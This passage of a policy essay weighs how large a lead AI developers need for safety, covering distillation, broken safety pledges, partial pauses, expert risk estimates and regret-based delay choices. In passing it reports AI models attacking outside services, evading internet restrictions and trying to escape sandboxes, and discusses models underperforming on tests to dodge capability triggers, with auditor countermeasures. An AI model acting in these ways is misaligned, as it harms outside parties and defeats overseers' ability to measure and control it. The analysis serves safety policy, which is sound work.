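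Holding back a model can also protect a lead, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. But it makes the lead harder for everyone else to judge.

According to AISI, a lead of closed models over open ones also gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw, companies with access to it have a few months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Users of the downloaded model can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it. A pause by the closed developers would postpone the next set of abilities, but it wouldn't give defenders more time to prepare for those already released.

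### Why a lead shrinks when its holder slows down

How quickly followers can catch up with a leader that slows down depends on how they have been keeping pace. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an IFP estimate that this advantage would put American models about 13 months ahead if Chinese companies didn't use distillation. Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, so distillation would account for cutting the lead in half.

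This estimate also suggests that more chips would add little to the lead. If every doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months, each adds a little over three. Export controls strict enough to raise the American advantage from 16 times to 32 times would then add about three months, or half that if distillation continued to recover the same fraction of the lead.

The amount of copying is disputed. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot used distillation and trained on restricted American chips in other countries. The Chinese embassy called these accusations entirely unfounded. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of a model's ability came from a rival's outputs.

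Chinese companies can also use methods that American researchers discovered, whether the researchers published them or spies stole them. Chinese progress would therefore slow if American progress did, which is why the AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing.

Scher and colleagues' shorter estimate of six months is plausible if China keeps its present speed, but the longer one is more plausible if distillation is as important as IFP thinks. Even then, rivals would still have what they had copied before a halt, and they could keep learning from models that American companies continued to sell.

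Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. If those projects depend on copying the leaders, democracies could slow down by more than that without being overtaken.

Because AI models can be stolen, a leading company could keep more of its lead by slowing down to improve security. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government. Suppose a company could build a superhuman AI in 12 months but needed 15 months to secure its systems. If it finished in 12, spies could steal the model immediately, leaving the company with no lead. If it spent the extra three months on security, its rival would have to do the remaining research itself.

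Publishing research can also shrink a lead, so the AI Futures Project would publish only safety work unless other countries joined in. Keeping other research secret does little to protect the lead if Chinese companies steal the methods.

American companies could also lose their lead more slowly, as customers switch to cheaper Chinese models. El Financiero describes a San Francisco start-up, Polsia, that cut its AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 a month by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem. If American companies stopped improving their products, more customers might decide that the better model wasn't worth the price, and their money would help Chinese companies buy compute. This effect is probably small for now, since China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic,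 according to 80,000 Hours.

### What leaders promised

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute is the best-known promise to spend resources on safety, but Fortune reported that the company didn't keep it. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute, less than a year after forming it.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because the 20 percent applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose it had reserved a fifth of its 2023 capacity for all four years of the pledge while its total capacity doubled every year. Safety would have received 3.7 percent of the compute over the four years. If capacity had doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the figure would have been 0.4 percent. (The pledge would have been worth more if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

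Pledging a share of future compute would avoid this problem, but auditors would still struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

Anthropic's policy had committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

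A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses while a careless rival is level with it, the rival goes ahead and the danger may be no smaller. But with leads as short as those in the table above, a company could nearly always say its lead was too small to pause. The new policy therefore lets the company keep racing when the race is close, which is when racing is most likely to make it careless.

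### What leaders gave up

The most useful disclosed figure for current spending is still Anthropic's estimate that it used 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety in one week of July. If research and development uses half to three quarters of the company's compute, that is 3 to 4.5 percent of the total. By coincidence, OpenAI's pledge would have provided about the same share if the company had kept it and doubled its compute every year.

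By the calculation in an earlier section, the 6 percent share uses up about eleven days over an 18-month takeoff, which is less than a tenth of a four-month lead over China. The rest of the lead can be used for other purposes, such as selling better models or starting the next training run sooner.

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish how they divide their compute, but doubts they will do so voluntarily, because it isn't in their competitive interest. Figures on how they divide their staff would also be useful, but would have the same classification problem. An engineer who makes models follow instructions more reliably could count as a safety researcher or a product developer.

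Since July 2026, companies have also paused or delayed work for safety reasons. After OpenAI's unreleased models attacked outside services, the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, stopped its external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks.

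These accounts come mainly from the companies themselves. The pauses were also partial, so their full length can't simply be subtracted from a lead. A company that stops one kind of training can continue with others, prepare data or improve its software, which may help its researchers work faster when training resumes. If a two-week pause delays the next model by only one week, the company has given up one week of its lead.

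A pause also does not necessarily add to safety knowledge. Repairing a sandbox makes the next experiment safer, but it may teach researchers little about why a model tried to escape. The companies would have to disclose what they did with the idle compute and what their researchers learned before anyone could judge how much the pause had improved safety.

### Does competition consume every lead?

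On a pessimistic reading, companies will always use their leads to stay ahead. OpenAI didn't deliver the compute it promised for safety research, and Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise because its rivals might not stop. Both companies spend far more on capability than on safety. If companies drop safety commitments when keeping them would hurt their business, a longer lead won't help, because they will use it to earn more money or get further ahead.

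Events after July count against this reading. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work even though competition hadn't weakened, with Google releasing four frontier models in about five weeks in the autumn. Anthropic's six-week delay was longer than three of the five leads in the table. El Financiero reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved unpredictably. Incidents and public pressure can evidently make a leading developer accept a delay when a promise alone did not.

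It is less clear that they can make a leader accept a long pause. The companies had their own reasons to stop while their models were attacking outsiders, including the risk of lawsuits and regulation. A company that pauses for those reasons might return to full speed once it has fixed the immediate problem. OpenAI and Anthropic also both paused in August, so each had less to fear from the other than if it had paused alone.

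The evidence therefore fits a limited version of the optimistic reading. Leading companies will give up weeks of their lead after an incident, especially if a close competitor is in similar trouble. But there is no example yet of a leading company giving up most of its lead to do safety research before anything had gone wrong, which is what Plan C requires. A funder who offers a longer lead without conditions would be relying on behaviour that nobody has observed.

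Governments have an even weaker record. El Financiero says that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead over China the United States would need to slow down safely, nobody had a clear answer. Many wanted stricter export controls so that the country would feel more comfortable slowing down.

Qian thinks this is mainly a psychological problem. Tests have consistently found Chinese models behind for a year, but people worry that the tests have missed something, or that China's strengths in other fields will soon give it an advantage in AI. She argues that many of these fears rest on misleading evidence, for instance when people mistake China's ambitions for achievements.

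Some caution is justified, since the tests cover few unreleased models and their results differ by several months. But if officials respond by asking for a larger lead every time, they will never use the one they have. A government that wants a lead for safety should therefore say in advance how many months would be enough for it to begin slowing down.

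## How well can the risk of catastrophe be estimated?

To say in advance how many months of lead would be enough, a government needs some idea of how dangerous AI is and how much extra time would reduce the danger. Experts have published many estimates of the overall chance of a catastrophe, but hardly any of how a head start would change that chance.

### Which probabilities matter?

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, and both think a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to finish first. Anna thinks the risk is 5 percent if the careful developer wins and 35 percent if the careless one does. Ben puts these risks at 19 and 21 percent. Anna also thinks each month of delay by both developers removes 1 percent of the remaining risk, while Ben thinks it removes 8 percent.

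| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| The careful developer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent | 11 percent | 19 percent |
| Both developers take a year longer | 18 percent | 7 percent |

Anna should support a head start for the careful developer, while Ben should support slowing all developers down. A survey that asked them only for the total risk would not show that they disagree.

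In this simple case, the benefit of a head start is:

fall in risk = rise in the careful developer's chance of winning × gap in risk between the developers

The total risk of catastrophe doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent with the careful developer and 6 percent with the careless one expects a given head start to lower the risk by 1.2 points. Someone who puts it at 38 and 42 percent expects the same reduction, because the difference between the two developers is still 4 points.

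An estimate of total risk also doesn't show why delay might help or harm. In Gan's model, for example, delay lowers the risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to outweigh the danger of extra months with dangerous models.

Another problem is that a low estimate for AI could mean either that the technology is safe anyway or that the forecaster expects people to work hard on making it safe. A reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with asteroids. If astronomers were certain to find and divert any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but people would still need to divert asteroids. The useful figure is the risk if nobody does anything. That is easy to define for asteroids but not for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of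 ordinary product development.

### What experts estimate

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in forecasting. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller FRI project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. FRI also runs LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues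 (2025) introduce in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's newest figures on catastrophe, from May and June 2026.

| Exercise | What counts as a catastrophe | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, published 2024 | Extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction | Median about 5 percent |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts: median 3 percent, middle half from 0.25 to 12 percent. Superforecasters: median 0.38 percent, top quarter above 1 percent |
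| Adversarial collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Worried group 20 percent, sceptical group 0.12 percent |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills over 10 percent of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median expert: 2 percent if progress is slow until 2030, 10 percent if it is rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Misaligned AI causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean about 17 percent without new safeguards, 9 percent with them |

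Estimates vary partly because the questions differ. The AI Impacts question has no deadline. It asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. The median of about 5 percent cited in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) is for the "extremely bad" outcome.

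The estimates depend even more on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. LEAP's median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by then is 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Saeri and colleagues report a higher risk for five years than most of the others do for the rest of the century, probably because they set a low bar for financial losses. They warn that small changes in their definition could shift the results.

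Answers to unusual questions are also easy to misreport. FRI asked LEAP members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 percent, which FRI first presented as an ordinary probability. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert can be sure that 23 percent of the panel will give this answer without thinking that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance of happening.

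But wording can't explain the gap between people who answered the same question. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. In the tournament, the upper-quartile AI expert's estimate was more than 30 times the median superforecaster's, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

### Does anyone ask about delay or developers?

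None of these questions compares one developer with another. LEAP's comparison of slow and rapid progress is the closest to a question about delay. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists among its members agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which supports the case for delay.

The size of the fall, from 10 to 2 percent, doesn't show how much a deliberate one-year slowdown would reduce the risk. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. Progress may be slow because powerful AI is very hard to build, and the world could be safer for that reason. A deliberate slowdown wouldn't have the same effect, because it wouldn't make AI any harder to build.

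Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates partly assume such rules, so using those estimates to argue against the rules would be circular.

Saeri and colleagues compare a world with no additional safeguards with one where governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be, so one might have pictured a year's delay and another better testing. The drop from 17 to 9 percent suggests that experts think policy can help a lot, but it can't be used to estimate how much any particular policy would help.

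Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A to E vary with the time available for safety work, which makes them more relevant than any of the surveys. But they are one person's judgement, and the plans differ in several ways besides time.

### How developers rate themselves

Developers have also published ratings of their own risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under the latest version of the company's safety policy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in the August edition, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now do too well on the best tests for the results to be informative.

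These ratings are words, so an outsider can't tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means twice the risk or a hundred times. They also cover only Anthropic's own systems. A reader who accepted every rating still wouldn't know whether the world would be safer with Anthropic ahead of its competitors, or how much another six months of lead would help.

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments in early 2026. In *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), it agreed that the risk from misaligned actions by that model was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence isn't available when someone is deciding whether to train or release a model. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk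 Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The risk of catastrophe from superintelligent systems is hard to estimate because nobody has records of such systems, whereas insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of many similar drivers. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths so far to establish a trend. Even a good trend would describe current AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

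Scientists can sometimes estimate the risk of a disaster that no one has observed. They have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, for example, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones and use physics to calculate the damage. But no comparable theory connects an AI model cheating on a test to one taking over a country.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI estimates the risk of catastrophe by multiplying his probabilities for six steps, each of which assumes the previous ones. By 2070, it would have to be possible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65 percent), and people would need strong incentives to build them (80 percent). Aligned systems would have to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive (40 percent). Some misaligned systems would then have to seek power in very damaging ways (65 percent), permanently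 disempower humanity (40 percent), and thereby cause an existential catastrophe (95 percent). The result is about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

A structure like this could help in deciding the size of a head start, because a forecaster could estimate the probability of each step separately for each developer. If a careful developer halved the probability of one step and left the others unchanged, the overall probability of catastrophe would also halve. Carlsmith, however, gave one set of figures for the whole world.

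Dividing a question into steps can also distort the answer. Someone who is reluctant to give any step more than 80 percent will put the risk of catastrophe at no more than 41 percent with four steps and 11 percent with ten. When the steps lead to safety instead, the same reluctance can overstate the risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes such a chain in Anthropic's August report: a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, the company would notice at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. If each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has only a 66 percent chance of being true.

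Uncertainty about each step makes the overall risk even harder to estimate. Suppose a disaster requires four steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 20 or 80 percent. If the four are unrelated, the average risk is 6 percent, but the median is under 3 percent because a few very dangerous possibilities pull up the average. Bates makes a similar point in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. His best estimate is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks the risk is probably below 3 percent. The average is still the right figure for a decision that can't wait, but the lower median suggests that further research might show the danger to be small.

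If the probabilities of the same four steps are all high or all low together, the average risk rises from 6 to 21 percent, even though the estimates for each individual step are unchanged. Real estimates often depend on each other in this way. For example, Anthropic's most important claim is that its models probably can't undermine oversight without being noticed. It then treats the absence of observed scheming as evidence that several kinds of misalignment are rare. If the first claim is wrong, the claims that these kinds of misalignment are rare all lose much of their support together.

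The people who estimate the risk may also have a stake in the answer. A company has an incentive to rate its own products as safe, and even an honest company can be wrong about its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a safeguard gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but any estimate from that period that relied on the filters was too optimistic.

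Independent experts may lean the other way. In AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that worries about existential risk are common among forecasters. Averaging the experts' estimates won't remove a bias that most of them share.

Finally, AI changes faster than people can study it. Anthropic's August report described its systems as they were on 15 July, so it left out Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Surveys have the same problem. In April 2026, FRI told LEAP members that the best AI model could complete software tasks about 1.5 hours long with 80 percent reliability, and asked them to forecast that length for the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their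 AI Timelines* reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### How good have the forecasters been?

Thirty-eight of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions now have answers, so we can check some of the predictions. The participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. For this result and three AI benchmarks, experts had on average given what happened about a 25 percent chance, and superforecasters about 10 percent.

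The forecasters expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than there was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the extrapolation either.

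These results weaken one reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that if we trust any of the estimates, we should trust the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because superforecasters are better trained in forecasting. But the superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

There is some reason for everyone to raise their estimates of catastrophe now, since LEAP's median expert thinks the risk by 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid. But FRI found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants were on short-run questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Correctly predicting how AI will do on mathematics tests doesn't guarantee being right about whether a very capable AI would turn against people.

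Even a long record of accurate forecasts wouldn't tell us whose estimate of a rare disaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally accurate except that they never give a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, the two would have to make around a hundred million predictions before the first was 95 percent likely to have the better score. The second could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for an entire career without anyone noticing.

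### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They don't object to forecasting itself, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced LEAP. They think forecasts of nearer milestones can be useful, because they can soon be checked against events.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts people owes them reasons, and a forecaster's hunch is a poor reason to stop a company from releasing an open model. Numbers can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. They want governments to reject restrictions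 on AI development and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

Aryeh Englander replies in a comment at AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary or likely to increase it. He adds that policies should also be worthwhile if the risk turns out to be high. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities at least makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right.

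A further reply is that a government can't avoid acting as if it had an estimate. Suppose it thinks each month of delay does as much harm as half a percentage point of catastrophe risk. If it rejects a 12-month slowdown on the merits, it is acting as if the slowdown would lower the risk by less than six points. If it also rejects a subsidy that would cost the equivalent of one point and make a careful developer 20 points more likely to win, it is acting as if that developer is less than five points safer than its rival. Officials who don't write down their estimates still rely on them, but nobody else can criticise them.

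This reply doesn't improve the estimates, and a government may reject a policy for other reasons, such as a lack of legal authority. Narayanan and Kapoor would also answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a strong argument against banning a product because of a survey, but a much weaker one against funding safety research or subsidising a careful developer's compute, because those policies cost taxpayers money but don't forbid anything.

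FRI could also ask its LEAP panel better questions, including how likely a catastrophe is if a particular company finishes first, and how likely it is if every company takes a year longer. Some related questions would have answers within a year or two, such as which companies will have the most serious incidents and whether waiting longer before using a new model leads to fewer of them. Those answers would be weak evidence about a takeover, but they would concern how much companies differ and how much delay helps, which the value of a head start depends on.

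## How can the size be set when the risk is unknown?

Officials who distrust every estimate of the risk still have to choose a delay, because doing nothing means choosing a delay of zero. They can look for a delay that would work tolerably well whether the risk is large or small.

### A delay that is never badly wrong

The curve used earlier to relate risk to delay started at a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. With each month of delay doing as much harm as half a percentage point of risk, the best delay was about 37 months. If the risk at full speed is only 10 percent and nothing else changes, the curve becomes:

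risk = 1 − exp(−0.105 × exp(−d / 12))

The best delay (d) falls to about six months.

Someone who can't tell which curve is right can compare delays by their regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the true risk is 75 percent. A 37-month delay leaves a risk of 6.2 percent and adds a delay penalty of 18.5 points, for a total of 24.7. A six-month delay leaves a risk of 56.9 percent and adds a penalty of 3 points, for a total of 59.9, so its regret is about 35 points. If the true risk is 10 percent, the 37-month delay has a regret of about 10 points.

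| Delay | Regret if the risk is 75 percent | Regret if the risk is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 6 months | 35.2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| 24 months | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 37 months | 0 | 9.8 |

A cautious official might choose the delay that minimizes the larger of the two possible regrets, a rule called minimax regret. Here that delay is about 24.2 months, which gives a regret of 4.3 points whether the true risk is 10 or 75 percent. If the risk is between those values, the regret is smaller.

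This method doesn't require a probability for each level of risk, but somebody has to decide which levels to take seriously, and the answer depends heavily on that decision.

| Range of risks admitted | Delay with the smallest worst regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 percent | 12 months | 0.7 points |
| 1 to 75 percent | 20 months | 9.0 points |
| 10 to 75 percent | 24 months | 4.3 points |
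| 10 to 90 percent | 28 months | 6.0 points |
| 25 to 75 percent | 29 months | 1.7 points |

An official who dismisses the 75 percent figure as alarmist cuts the delay from 24 months to 12. That judgement affects the delay much as assigning a probability would. A delay of 24 months is also the best choice for someone who gives the 75 percent case a one-in-three chance and the 10 percent case a two-in-three chance. With even odds, the best delay would be 29 months, and with a one-in-five chance of the 75 percent case, it would be 19.

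The minimax delay also depends on how much harm delay does. If each month of delay does a full point of harm instead of half a point, the minimax delay for the 10 to 75 percent range drops to about 15 months.

The disagreement about risk makes less difference for a single developer. Suppose a leader has at most 13 months available, as in the earlier example with a slow rival. To minimize its worst-case regret, it should use about 12.5 months if the risk could be anywhere from 10 to 75 percent, and about 11 months if the risk could be as low as 1 percent. Both are nearly all of its available time. The choice of range matters mostly for treaties and large subsidies, which could add years.

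### Fixing the compute shares in advance

These calculations leave the starting risk open but assume that everyone knows how quickly delay makes AI safer. Gan's test does roughly the opposite by keeping the danger of unprotected models fixed and varying how safety research works.

In this test, a regulator has to divide a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers before the takeoff begins, and can't change the division later. The usual limits of 11.5 percent of customers' services and 12 months of delay apply. Gan considers 13 versions of safety research. In some, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as in his baseline, or loses half its value as models get stronger. In others, it becomes more productive over time, or the danger continues after the takeoff ends. A computer tries 11,804 divisions in every version and picks the division whose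 worst regret across the versions is smallest.

If customers can use all the compute that research releases after the takeoff, the winning division gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, its regret is zero, meaning that a regulator who knew exactly how safety research worked would have chosen the same division. The regret in these versions stays at or below 0.28 points with larger budgets or other assumptions about customers, and at or below 1.13 points when Gan changes other parts of the model, such as the length of the takeoff.

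The regulator loses so little by committing early because it already knows which divisions are feasible. The speed of capability research and the services that customers lose don't depend on whether safety research is productive. The ranking of the feasible divisions also hardly changes from one version to the next.

The result is different if safety work also advances capability. Gan supposes that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. Better models then reach customers sooner, so customers lose less from the rule than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this would have directed more resources to safety research, and not knowing it makes the outcome up to 5.9 points worse.

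Finding out in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate this regret, while finding out whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it. If Gan is right, a government can set a safety share before it knows how much the research will achieve, but should first measure how much the work advances capability. The AI Futures Project suggests having auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using the insights from its safety experiments in its best models. A company might hide such gains to avoid a stricter rule.

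If that measurement showed spillover, Gan's informed regulator would require more safety work, whereas the AI Futures Project would keep the safety minimum low until the work produced little capability progress. The responses probably differ because Gan's regulator also sets the share for capability research, so it can offset any unwanted acceleration in a way that a regulator controlling only the safety minimum can't.

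A division can have low regret and still leave a high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the winning division leaves a 97 percent chance of catastrophe, and its regret is zero only because no other permitted division does better. Gan also compares only constant divisions. When the technology is known, his front-loaded plans cut the risk by several more percentage points at the same cost to customers, and the regret figures don't count this missed reduction. Most importantly, the test fixes the sacrifice at 11.5 percent, so it can show how to use a sacrifice of that size but not whether the size is right.

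### Promising a risk limit and a deadline together

A government could promise results instead of effort, such as keeping the monthly risk below a ceiling and keeping any delay too short for a rival to overtake. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that nobody can guarantee both without knowing something about how productive safety research is.

Without safety research, the final model in his scenario would be 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling. With 30 months available, including the year of delay, the lowest productivity that could possibly be enough is:

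minimum productivity = ln(57) / (fastest monthly learning × months available)

The fastest monthly learning is the amount the lab would learn in a month with all its compute in safety research at baseline productivity. Gan puts this at 0.236, so the result is 4.05 / (0.236 × 30), or 0.57. If safety research might be less than 57 percent as productive as the baseline, no rule can guarantee that both promises are kept.

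The same calculation gives a minimum size for the head start:

delay needed ≥ 17.2 months / productivity − 18 months

At a quarter of the baseline productivity, the lab needs at least 51 months of delay, and at a tenth it needs almost 13 years. If productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite head start would guarantee staying under this ceiling. Even these figures are too low, because they assume that the lab puts all its compute into safety research throughout and still finishes its models.

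Doubling the ceiling on monthly risk lowers the required productivity only from 0.57 to 0.47, while a second year of delay lowers it to 0.41.

Gan's plan, a year of safety research followed by the original development path, definitely works if productivity is at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether a suitable plan exists. Gan's plan also depends on early research remaining useful. In a version of the scenario where half of safety knowledge loses its value as models improve, the plan works only if productivity is above the baseline.

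Nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing hazard, and Gan points out that Amodei's optimism about it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on. Better evidence would be valuable even if it didn't change the ceiling. A regulator who can rule out only productivity below 0.69 has to take 13 percent of customers' services over five years to keep its promises. Ruling out everything below the baseline would reduce that to 4.1 percent. Researchers could start by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

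A government without such evidence has to choose between limiting the risk and limiting the delay, because it can't guarantee both. If it enforces the risk ceiling, the length of the delay is uncertain. In Gan's simulations, a lab that slows down just enough to obey the ceiling delays for 12 months if safety research is as productive as in the baseline, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If the government fixes compute shares instead, the delay stays at 12 months but the risk is uncertain. If safety research achieves nothing, shares of 25 percent for safety and 7.7 percent for capability raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the lab spends longer with dangerous models and learns nothing from it.

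Fixed shares make more sense when a dangerous rival is close behind, and a ceiling when a treaty can last for years. The ceiling should cover total risk as well as monthly risk, because a lab that stayed exactly at Gan's monthly ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Learning during the delay

Governments can set the length of the delay in stages. In the regret table, the first six months are worthwhile whether the risk is 10 or 75 percent, so a leader could wait that long and then decide whether to continue. If it knew the true risk by then, it would have no regret. If finding out took a year, its regret would be at most 0.6 points, compared with 4.3 for a fixed delay of 24 months.

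Most of that benefit disappears if the evidence is unreliable. If a test at month six wrongly shows that the risk is low, the leader launches and its regret is 35 points. When the danger is real, relying on a test that misses it more than about one time in eight is worse on average than waiting 24 months. Companies that want to launch have an incentive to look for reassuring results, so a rule that responds to evidence needs safeguards against biased testing.

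Under a **capability trigger**, restrictions start when AI reaches a specified level of ability. Officials have to measure that ability, including in models that a company uses only internally. IFP proposes triggers for automated AI research but says policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast how quickly it is changing.

A company could avoid a trigger by making its models do badly on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. The auditors could train a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden abilities appear, and use AI systems to search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Keeping some of the tests private would make it harder for the company to prepare for them.

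A late trigger could be disastrous. Suppose a rule should take effect when capability is halfway between the start and end of the takeoff. On Gan's full-speed path, the lab gets there after about 15 months, and there is a 29 percent chance that a catastrophe has already happened. That chance rises to 39 percent if officials take a month to recognise the milestone, and to 53 percent if they take two.

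By that time, a pause might not help. Gan calculates that stopping development and moving the compute to safety research lowers the risk only if the pause starts before month 16.7. After that, the lab's current model is so dangerous, and so little development remains for the research to make safer, that pausing adds more risk than it removes. This assumes that the lab keeps using the model during the pause, so withdrawing the model would be a better response to a late warning than only halting development of its successor.

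A trigger can also be too early. In one version of the scenario, safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff, but half of early knowledge loses its value. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and a year of delay, both promises can be kept only if officials time the pause to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks. An earlier pause doesn't produce enough lasting knowledge, and a later one starts after the lab has broken the ceiling.

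Setting several triggers, each with its own amount of delay, would be safer than relying on one. An early trigger could require a six-month delay, which would do little harm even if the danger is small, and later triggers could extend it. Companies would then know in advance how much delay they would face for crossing each threshold.

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. If developers need an approved safety case to continue, the delay lasts until they produce one, so nobody has to choose its length in advance. This requirement also stops development when officials can't tell how capable a model is, whereas a capability trigger would let it continue.

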